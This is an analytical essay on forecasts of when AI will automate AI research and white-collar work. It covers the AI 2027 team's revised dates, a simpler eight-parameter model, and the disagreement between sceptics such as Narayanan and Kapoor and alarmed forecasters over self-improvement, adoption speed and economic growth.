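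The last method runs the model many times with different settings and discards the runs that don't fit the observation. This observation is so surprising that the few remaining runs have extreme settings. When the forecasters also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later. They investigated why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion, so the model's February date deserves less weight than the simpler extrapolations.

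The 1.7 is uncertain too. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate of the total acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The same calculation with 1.4 gives an AI-driven speed-up of 1.3. Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

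Lifland made the largest revision. In August he had forecast January 2030 for the Automated Coder, which comes before a superhuman researcher in the model. His date therefore moved at least two years earlier within three months.

In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

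### How AI 2027's own predictions turned out

The scenario contained enough numbers for the forecasters to grade it. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. The forecasters raised this figure to about 75% in July, and in August they gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them.

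In AI 2027, the fast phase begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. If events move at 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, and the fast phase would begin at the end of 2027. At 75% of the pace, they become 28, and it would begin in August 2027.

Some predictions were much further off than the 65% average suggests. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the forecasters' own estimate, uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level in February. It argued that the 65% came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are less directly related to what AI can do in practice. The forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue, which was at 80% of the predicted level in February, had since overtaken the prediction. They had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began, which accounts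 for part of the low uplift score.

The forecasters said their biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI, because the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no change. They had also expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. They were more accurate about the gap between Chinese and American models, which they predicted would be about six months. One estimate is now four months.

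By November, the forecasters thought AI was speeding up progress as much as the scenario had shown for five months later. Going from 17% of the predicted uplift to five months ahead of schedule would be an extraordinary change in nine months. The two figures measure slightly different things, though, and some of the apparent change probably comes from the difficulty of measuring either.

### A model with eight parameters instead of 33

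The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and its authors set many of them by intuition. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa described an alternative with eight in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It can be written as two equations. The first gives the share of AI research that AI can do:

f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v

Here f is that share, C is computing power, S is the efficiency of the company's algorithms, E is the value of C × S at which AI can do half the work, and v is how quickly greater ability turns into automation. The second equation gives the growth of S:

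growth of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is the number of human researchers, and dividing it by 1 − f applies Amdahl's law. The constants α and ζ set how much labour and computing power help, and β sets how much harder each further improvement is to find.

The first equation alone gives a rough date. If v is one-third and AI could do 37.5% of the work in January 2026, the middle of Kwa's range, then f / (1 − f) starts at 0.6. It has to reach 99 for AI to do 99% of the work. That is a 165-fold rise, so C × S has to grow by 165 cubed, or about 4.5 million. Kwa assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold and efficiency fivefold each year, so C × S grows 13-fold a year and reaches that level in six years, around the start of 2032. In the full model, AI's help speeds this up, but slower growth in computing power after 2029 delays it, and the median is later in 2032.

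His assumptions are deliberately cautious. AI never does all of the research, and his model doesn't use the time horizon. He still got a date close to Lifland's at the time, so he took this as support for the general conclusions of the larger model. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it down.

His main objection concerns a parameter that sets whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. Changing it alone could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Take Lifland's 125 working years as the requirement, a horizon of 1.5 hours as the start and 4.5 months for the first doubling. Reaching the target takes just over 17 doublings:

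- If every doubling takes the same time, the wait is 6.5 years.
- If each takes 10% less time than the last, it is about three years.
- If each takes 10% more, it is about 16 years.

A physicist commenting on the December model thought constant doubling times were the natural assumption. He argued that an AI with a time horizon of about ten years would already be superhuman, since few programmers do more than ten years of programming in a career. Kokotajlo replied that this view was reasonable and that users could enter those assumptions into the model. With the figures above, they give a wait of about five years. In August the forecasters switched from relying on the time horizon to relying on uplift, as Kwa had suggested.

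The dates also assume that nobody slows AI down on purpose. The forecasters made this explicit in August, after finding that they had been vague about it and that some of them had already been assuming it. They argue that a forecast of what is technically possible is more informative than one that also guesses at politics. But readers who want to know when something will happen have to adjust the dates themselves. If a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by some date without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that delays it past then, the overall chance is 45%. The forecasters call for a pause, so they hope their dates prove too early.

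### When changing a forecast is a good sign

Other forecasters changed direction at about the same times. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* follows 15 forecasters, most of them individuals. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Dario Amodei, Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

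Survey averages can change just because different people answer. Following the same forecasters avoids this problem, but they don't all mean the same thing by AGI, and FutureSearch had to estimate some of their ranges. The forecasters also read the same METR charts, so their agreement isn't 15 independent pieces of evidence.

After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Greenblatt moved to later dates because an 80% horizon of one month by the start of 2028 looked unlikely. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* attributes a move to earlier dates to a mistaken estimate. The forecaster had expected AI's 50% horizon on easy-to-check software tasks to be four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it turned out to be about 20 times as long.

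By contrast, a forecaster discussing the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) first put their own dates between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked more closely and found that they were near Lifland's. The forecaster had seen no new evidence in between and admitted that these views weren't very stable. The AI Futures Project's December revision had a similar cause, but in that case the rethinking replaced a poor assumption with a better one.

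Good forecasters should change their minds, but they shouldn't be able to predict in which direction. Someone who expects to give an event a 60% chance next month should give it 60% today. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that people reacted too little each time. Mowshowitz thinks many people who revised their forecasts in November should have done so months earlier. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that even his own forecasts from March 2025 had predicted slower progress than occurred.

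Going back and forth can be a sign of the opposite mistake, overreacting. One test is to square each change in a forecaster's probability and add up the squares until the question is settled. If the probabilities are well calibrated, this sum should average p(1 − p), where p is the first probability. For a forecast that starts at 50%, that is 0.25.

Lifland's forecasts can be put into this form by asking whether an Automated Coder will exist by January 2030. He gave about 50% in April 2025 and about 30% in December, if his forecast spread the probability evenly between its 10% date and its median. In August 2026 he was back at 50%. If he now gives 80%, the squared changes are 0.04, 0.04 and 0.09, which add up to 0.17. One sequence can't prove much, but this total is below the 0.25, even though his median moved later by more than two years and then earlier by more than four.

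## What do sceptics and alarmed forecasters disagree about?

Lifland's forecast dates moved by years in both directions between 2025 and 2026. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who have debated the AI 2027 team, saw the same models come out and kept their view that AI will take decades to change most work. The two sides agree on much about today's systems, but they disagree about whether AI research can speed itself up and how fast the rest of the economy could follow.

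### The main positions

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" but still compare it with electricity and the Industrial Revolution. They think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, but they expect people to outperform it in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. In a July 2026 talk, published as *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan describes four stages: better models, products built on them, early use, and changes in how organisations work. He argues that the last stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software.

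Brooks gave similar figures in August 2026. He thinks a research idea needs 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and that even software typically takes 20 years or more to reach mass use. Technologies that reshaped the world economy, such as electricity in homes and container shipping, needed more than 50 years of large-scale use to do so.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expect automation to take a long time but eventually to have enormous effects. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, they put the full automation of remote work around 2045 or later and doubted that AI would suddenly improve itself into superintelligence. They still expected the economy to double every year or two once machines can do the work. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in an earlier review of the arguments, they gave roughly even odds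 of "explosive growth" by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

AI 2027 forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Amodei also expects very fast progress and has warned of 10–20% unemployment, but he allows for some delay while companies adopt the technology.

### What the two camps agreed on in 2025

In November 2025, three AI 2027 authors published a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor in Asterisk, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a two-day workshop where people from both camps looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

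The statement depends on the term "strong AGI". This means AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. The signatories agreed on these points, among others:

- Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology. Industries will adopt it gradually, and people who lose a task to it will probably be able to switch to another.
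- If companies build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the results won't be normal at all.
- AI could beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.
- At the end of 2029, AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website.
- Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029.

They also agreed on some policies, including independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

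Most of the disagreement is about whether strong AGI will arrive soon. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build it in a laboratory because it needs feedback from real-world use, which limits how fast it can develop. AI 2027 predicts that it will follow quickly once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor have acknowledged that they are more likely to be wrong if that automation happens.

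Some of this common ground has since disappeared. The AI 2027 team only barely agreed about 2029, since its members' median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. In November 2026, the team gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028, so at least some members would probably no longer sign the statement. The statement also predicted that AI wouldn't be able to discover new science independently by early 2029. That prediction has looked weak since the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, although Claude didn't work fully independently, because the mathematician Levent Alpöge guided its approach.

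### Whether AI research speeds itself up

AI already does part of the work at leading AI companies. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, January 2026) described it as increasingly integral to the companies' research. Sceptics and alarmed forecasters disagree about whether this help speeds up progress, and whether faster progress then leads to AI that helps even more.

The best evidence that AI speeds up AI research is METR's study of Anthropic, which attributed most of a near-doubling in the speed of progress to AI. According to Lorica, METR examined internal data on computing power, staffing and the results of unreleased models, so it didn't have to rely on researchers' opinions of their own speed.

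In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The lab's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Yet on 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the lab, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also links self-improvement to the lab's faster launch schedule.

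These two statements can both be true. Suppose good ideas get harder to find, so that the same rate of progress takes 40% more research effort each year. If AI supplies the extra effort, the index keeps rising at its old rate instead of slowing. AI would then be a major factor without causing any acceleration. Google could also release models more often without improving them faster.

The statements aren't entirely consistent. In October Google attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment, not to help from AI. The October findings deserve more weight, because they rest on measurements and a company has little to gain from playing down its own progress. But they don't refute METR's results, because Google and Anthropic may use AI differently, and the low end of METR's range for Anthropic is close to no acceleration.

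Narayanan thinks people use "recursive self-improvement" for very different things. At one extreme, an AI tries many small changes to a model and keeps whatever raises its score, which engineers have automated for years. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers. He expects quick gains in speed and efficiency because a computer can check them, but not in creativity, which nobody knows how to test well.

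*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology in August 2026, describes an experiment by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues. They gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of resources to answer the main questions from two unpublished AI papers. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within a day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When AI reviewers pointed out real problems, the agents mostly added caveats. In both runs, the agents spent less than half of their budget for AI model use.

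Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach. The researchers list these limits and acknowledge that they are known for one side of the debate. A reader pointed out that some failures, such as stopping early, might come from the software running the agents, in which case better software could fix them without a better model.

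The two sides also disagree about how much efficiency gains alone can improve AI's abilities. In Kwa's simple model, described earlier, a tenfold gain in efficiency counts the same as ten times the computing power, so the efficiency gained by automating the checkable part of research already brings full automation closer. If Narayanan is right, some of that gain only lets AI do the same things with less computing power, and human judgement still limits progress.

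Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* takes a view in between, that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a sudden take-off. For example, if each round of improvement makes possible another one 70% as large, the total is only 3.3 times the first round, but if each makes possible one 10% larger, the total has no limit. METR's estimate for Anthropic shows a large gain so far, but not which of these patterns future gains will follow.

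### Whether adoption has to be slow

Narayanan expects AI agents that companies advertise as drop-in replacements for workers to follow the same pattern as electric power in factories. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric power but kept the belts and shafts that carried power around the building, which he says brought little benefit. The large gains came when owners rearranged factories around the assembly line, which also required new ways of hiring and training. Developing all this took 40 years.

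Brooks's examples include driverless cars. He saw a talk about one driving on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. In 2026 Waymo has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars. Brooks also argues in his mid-year review that "driverless" makes the service sound more autonomous than it is, because remote staff can give the cars instructions and gig workers come out to shut doors that passengers leave open.

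A reader asked Brooks whether these cycles were getting shorter. He replied that the reader was making the "this time is different" mistake, as people had with all his other examples. This reply dismisses the question too quickly. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn's study of 15 technologies in 166 countries, found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, which supports Brooks. But it also found that they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones, which supports his reader.

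AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits. The joint statement gives a reason why strong AGI might be different. By definition, it would learn and adapt at least as well as the best people, so unlike an electric motor, it could fit itself into an office that nobody had reorganised for it. This argument is about an AI that doesn't exist yet, so slow adoption of today's tools isn't strong evidence against it.

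AI companies' revenue has grown far faster than Brooks's timescales would suggest. Earlier in 2026, Todd thought the growth might be speeding up because of Anthropic (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Anthropic then took in $17 billion in the third quarter, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). But its quarter-on-quarter growth slowed to 47%, from 144% in the second quarter. OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion had hardly changed in two months, Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026).

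Together the two companies take in roughly $120 billion a year, or about 0.1% of world economic output. If their revenue grew by 47% every quarter, it would reach 10% of today's output in three years. Sales have grown faster than sceptics' historical examples would suggest, but they are still too small to show that AI is reshaping the economy. Revenue also measures what customers buy, and a firm can buy AI long before changing how it works.

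Software engineering is the best early test because programmers adopted AI agents sooner than people in most other professions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) use it as their main case in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. Narayanan divides the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering software that someone can take responsibility for. Writing code was perhaps a third of the work, so automating it entirely would make an engineer at most 1.5 times as productive. In every case of AI-related layoffs that he and Kapoor examined, the company was under financial pressure and had a reason to blame AI.

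This argument is persuasive about 2026, but it assumes that AI won't take over much of the deciding and delivering. Narayanan also gives the example of cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. But US teller employment has since fallen as customers moved to online banking, so a job that survives one technology can still shrink because of a later one.

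### Whether test results predict useful work

Both sides see a gap between benchmark scores and real work, but they disagree about its size. Narayanan and Kapoor think existing tests measure the work they are supposed to represent so poorly that even perfect scores wouldn't show that a job is easy to automate. AI 2027 treats the gap as smaller and uses some tests of research and software tasks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating its own development.

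Narayanan's more specific argument is about reliability. Suppose an agent scores 70% on a test. It might complete the same 70% of tasks every time, so an employer could give it only those tasks. Or it might have a 70% chance of completing any given task, in which case it would succeed five times in a row only 17% of the time and would need constant checking. METR's data on GPT-5, described earlier, showed a mixture of these two patterns.

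Narayanan's group measured reliability separately from accuracy, including whether agents still worked when their surroundings changed slightly and whether they could detect their own failures. Across about two years of models, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He concludes that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and working without a person.

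Results from Epoch AI in October 2026 show how much AI's performance on tests can differ from its performance at work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in six months, the best models went from struggling at a difficult strategy video game to winning over 90% of runs. The same newsletter concludes that AI can "not yet" automate Epoch's own work. Unlike a research article, the game has fixed rules and a clear result. But the models met nearly two-thirds of the criteria for Epoch's tasks, so their work has improved along with their test scores, though it is not yet good enough.

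### Whether physical work limits the whole economy

Even a superhuman AI researcher couldn't speed up everything. Narayanan gives the example of new medicines, which often need trials that involve thousands of patients and last 10 to 15 years. The same problem could hold back the whole economy if AI does desk work almost for free while people still do the building, cooking and nursing.

How much this matters depends on what people buy when desk work gets cheaper. Suppose half of all spending goes on desk work and half on physical work, and displaced office workers can move to physical jobs. The table shows how much total output could grow in two simple cases.

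| Cost of desk work | Output if people want both kinds in fixed proportions | Output if people keep spending half their money on each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tenth of today's | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| A hundredth of today's | 2 times | 10 times |
| Almost nothing | 2 times at most | No limit |

History looks more like the middle column. As machines made food and manufactured goods cheaper, people in rich countries spent a smaller share of their income on them and more on services that machines had barely changed. Economists call the resulting drag on growth Baumol's cost disease, and some of the estimates Karger and colleagues review include it.

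If robots could also do physical work, they would remove this limit, which is why Erdil and Besiroglu can expect slow progress at first and explosive growth later. In today's economy, doubling the number of machines without adding workers gives much less than double the output. If the machines are also the workers, doubling them doubles output, and some of that output can be more machines. An automated economy that could reproduce all its equipment in a year, and reinvested half of what it made, would grow by 50% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that regulation, physical limits or trouble controlling AI could prevent such growth. It would also require far more robots than exist today, and far more capable ones, and robots look unlikely to do most manual work before the 2040s.

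### Whether computing power can keep growing

Erdil and Besiroglu argued for long timelines partly on the grounds that AI had gained its main abilities during an enormous increase in computing power, which companies can't sustain indefinitely. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Capacity for running AI agents grew faster, 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, but largely because of newer chips, and Epoch expects that pace to slow too.

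If sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year, they rise tenfold every two and a half years. If, for illustration, each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power each year, spending has to rise about 1.8-fold a year, or tenfold in four years. Companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI data centres, so they would soon spend trillions. Electricity is another constraint. Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the largest operating AI data centre had 946 megawatts of computing equipment. One ten times as large would need the output of nine or ten big nuclear reactors.

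Slower growth in computing power would delay automation much more if algorithms also improved more slowly. Without any speed-up from AI, Kwa's model gives 99% automation of AI research around the start of 2032. If computing power grew only 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.6-fold, the date would move to 2033. But researchers need computing power for their experiments, so algorithms would probably improve more slowly too. If algorithmic efficiency also grew only 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, the date would be 2037.

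A slowdown around 2030 would therefore greatly affect forecasts of automation in the 2030s, but it would hardly affect the AI 2027 team's forecast for 2027 unless that forecast turns out to be wrong.

### What economists expect if progress is rapid

Published estimates of AI's economic effects differ enormously. Karger and colleagues cite one by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects realistic near-term adoption to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. They also cite a model of an economy with AGI in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year. These estimates assume AI with very different abilities, so disagreements about growth could come entirely from disagreements about what AI will be able to do.

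To test this, Karger and colleagues surveyed people from October 2025 to February 2026. They described three scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked how likely each was and what would happen to the economy in each. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere people can drive. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

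| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | 61% | 62% | 55% | 59% |
| Yearly US growth in the late 2040s, overall forecast | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. If it happened, their median forecast was that the share of American adults working or looking for work would fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050. They expected AI to cause about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million lost jobs. That would be a large change, but much smaller than most of the AI 2027 team would expect from such machines.

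The experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they had different views of how fast AI would improve. In a simplified example, everyone expects 2.5% growth without rapid AI progress. A forecaster who expects 3.5% growth with rapid progress, and raises the chance of that progress from 10% to 20%, raises their overall forecast by only 0.1 percentage points. A forecaster who keeps the chance at 14%, but expects rapid progress to bring 10% growth instead of 3.5%, raises theirs by 0.9 points.

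The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the same survey, lists the economists' reasons for expecting modest growth. Earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity, power plants and data centres take years to build, and an ageing population and trade wars could offset some of the gains. Some economists also pointed out that no developed country has sustained double-digit growth.

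An alarmed forecaster could reply that no developed country has had machines like those in the rapid scenario either. The US last had ten years of growth above 3.5% in 1992–2001, and it seems strange to expect about the same growth with robots that can do nearly any factory job faster than people. The economists were very uncertain about growth in that scenario, with a typical 80% range of 1% to 7%. They also may not be typical of their profession, because only about 3% of the experts invited completed the survey. However, adjusting for the economists' experience and location made little difference to the main results.

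In software, AI has already moved quickly through the scenarios. By September 2026, the best models succeeded about half the time on METR's tests at tasks that take a person about a working week. That success rate is below the moderate scenario's "almost all", and METR's tasks are cleaner than freelance jobs, but there are still four years to go. Robots and driverless taxis are much further behind.

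### Insiders and the public

Economists and AI experts gave similar chances of fast progress, but the gap was larger between one AI company's staff and the US public. In surveys from August 2026, reported in Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026), 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do.

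So the public isn't simply unaware of current AI. Anthropic staff may expect more because they have used unreleased models and watched each one improve on the last. But people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to join the company, and the survey can't separate these explanations. The question was also about capability, so an employee could answer yes and still agree with Narayanan about how long the economy will take to change.

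### How much evidence could change minds

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to try to settle a related dispute about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports that the concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other after long discussions.

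The participants also looked for questions, answerable by 2030, whose answers would change their minds the most. They expected one of the best to close the gap of 20 percentage points between their forecasts by only about one point. They were forecasting catastrophe, not automation, but the joint statement of 2025 has the same problem, because we can't learn who is right from the next few years if both sides expect the same things to happen.

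The table illustrates this with made-up numbers. A sceptic gives the fast view of AI a 10% chance of being right, and an alarmed forecaster gives it 80%. Both accept the probabilities in the middle columns and update by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds on the fast view by the ratio of those two probabilities.

| What happens | Chance if the fast view is right | Chance if the slow view is right | Sceptic's new belief in the fast view | Alarmed forecaster's new belief |
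| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI gets nearly full marks on another test | 95% | 80% | 12% | 83% |
| A superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2028 | 85% | 5% | 65% | 99% |
| No such researcher exists by then | 15% | 95% | 2% | 39% |

After another high test score, the sceptic and the alarmed forecaster would both shift their views slightly in the same direction and remain about as far apart. Either answer to the question about 2028 would cut the gap roughly in half. In 2025 the two camps could hardly find a question like that. They have one now that the AI 2027 team has moved its forecast to 2027, as long as both sides can agree beforehand on what would count as a superhuman AI researcher.
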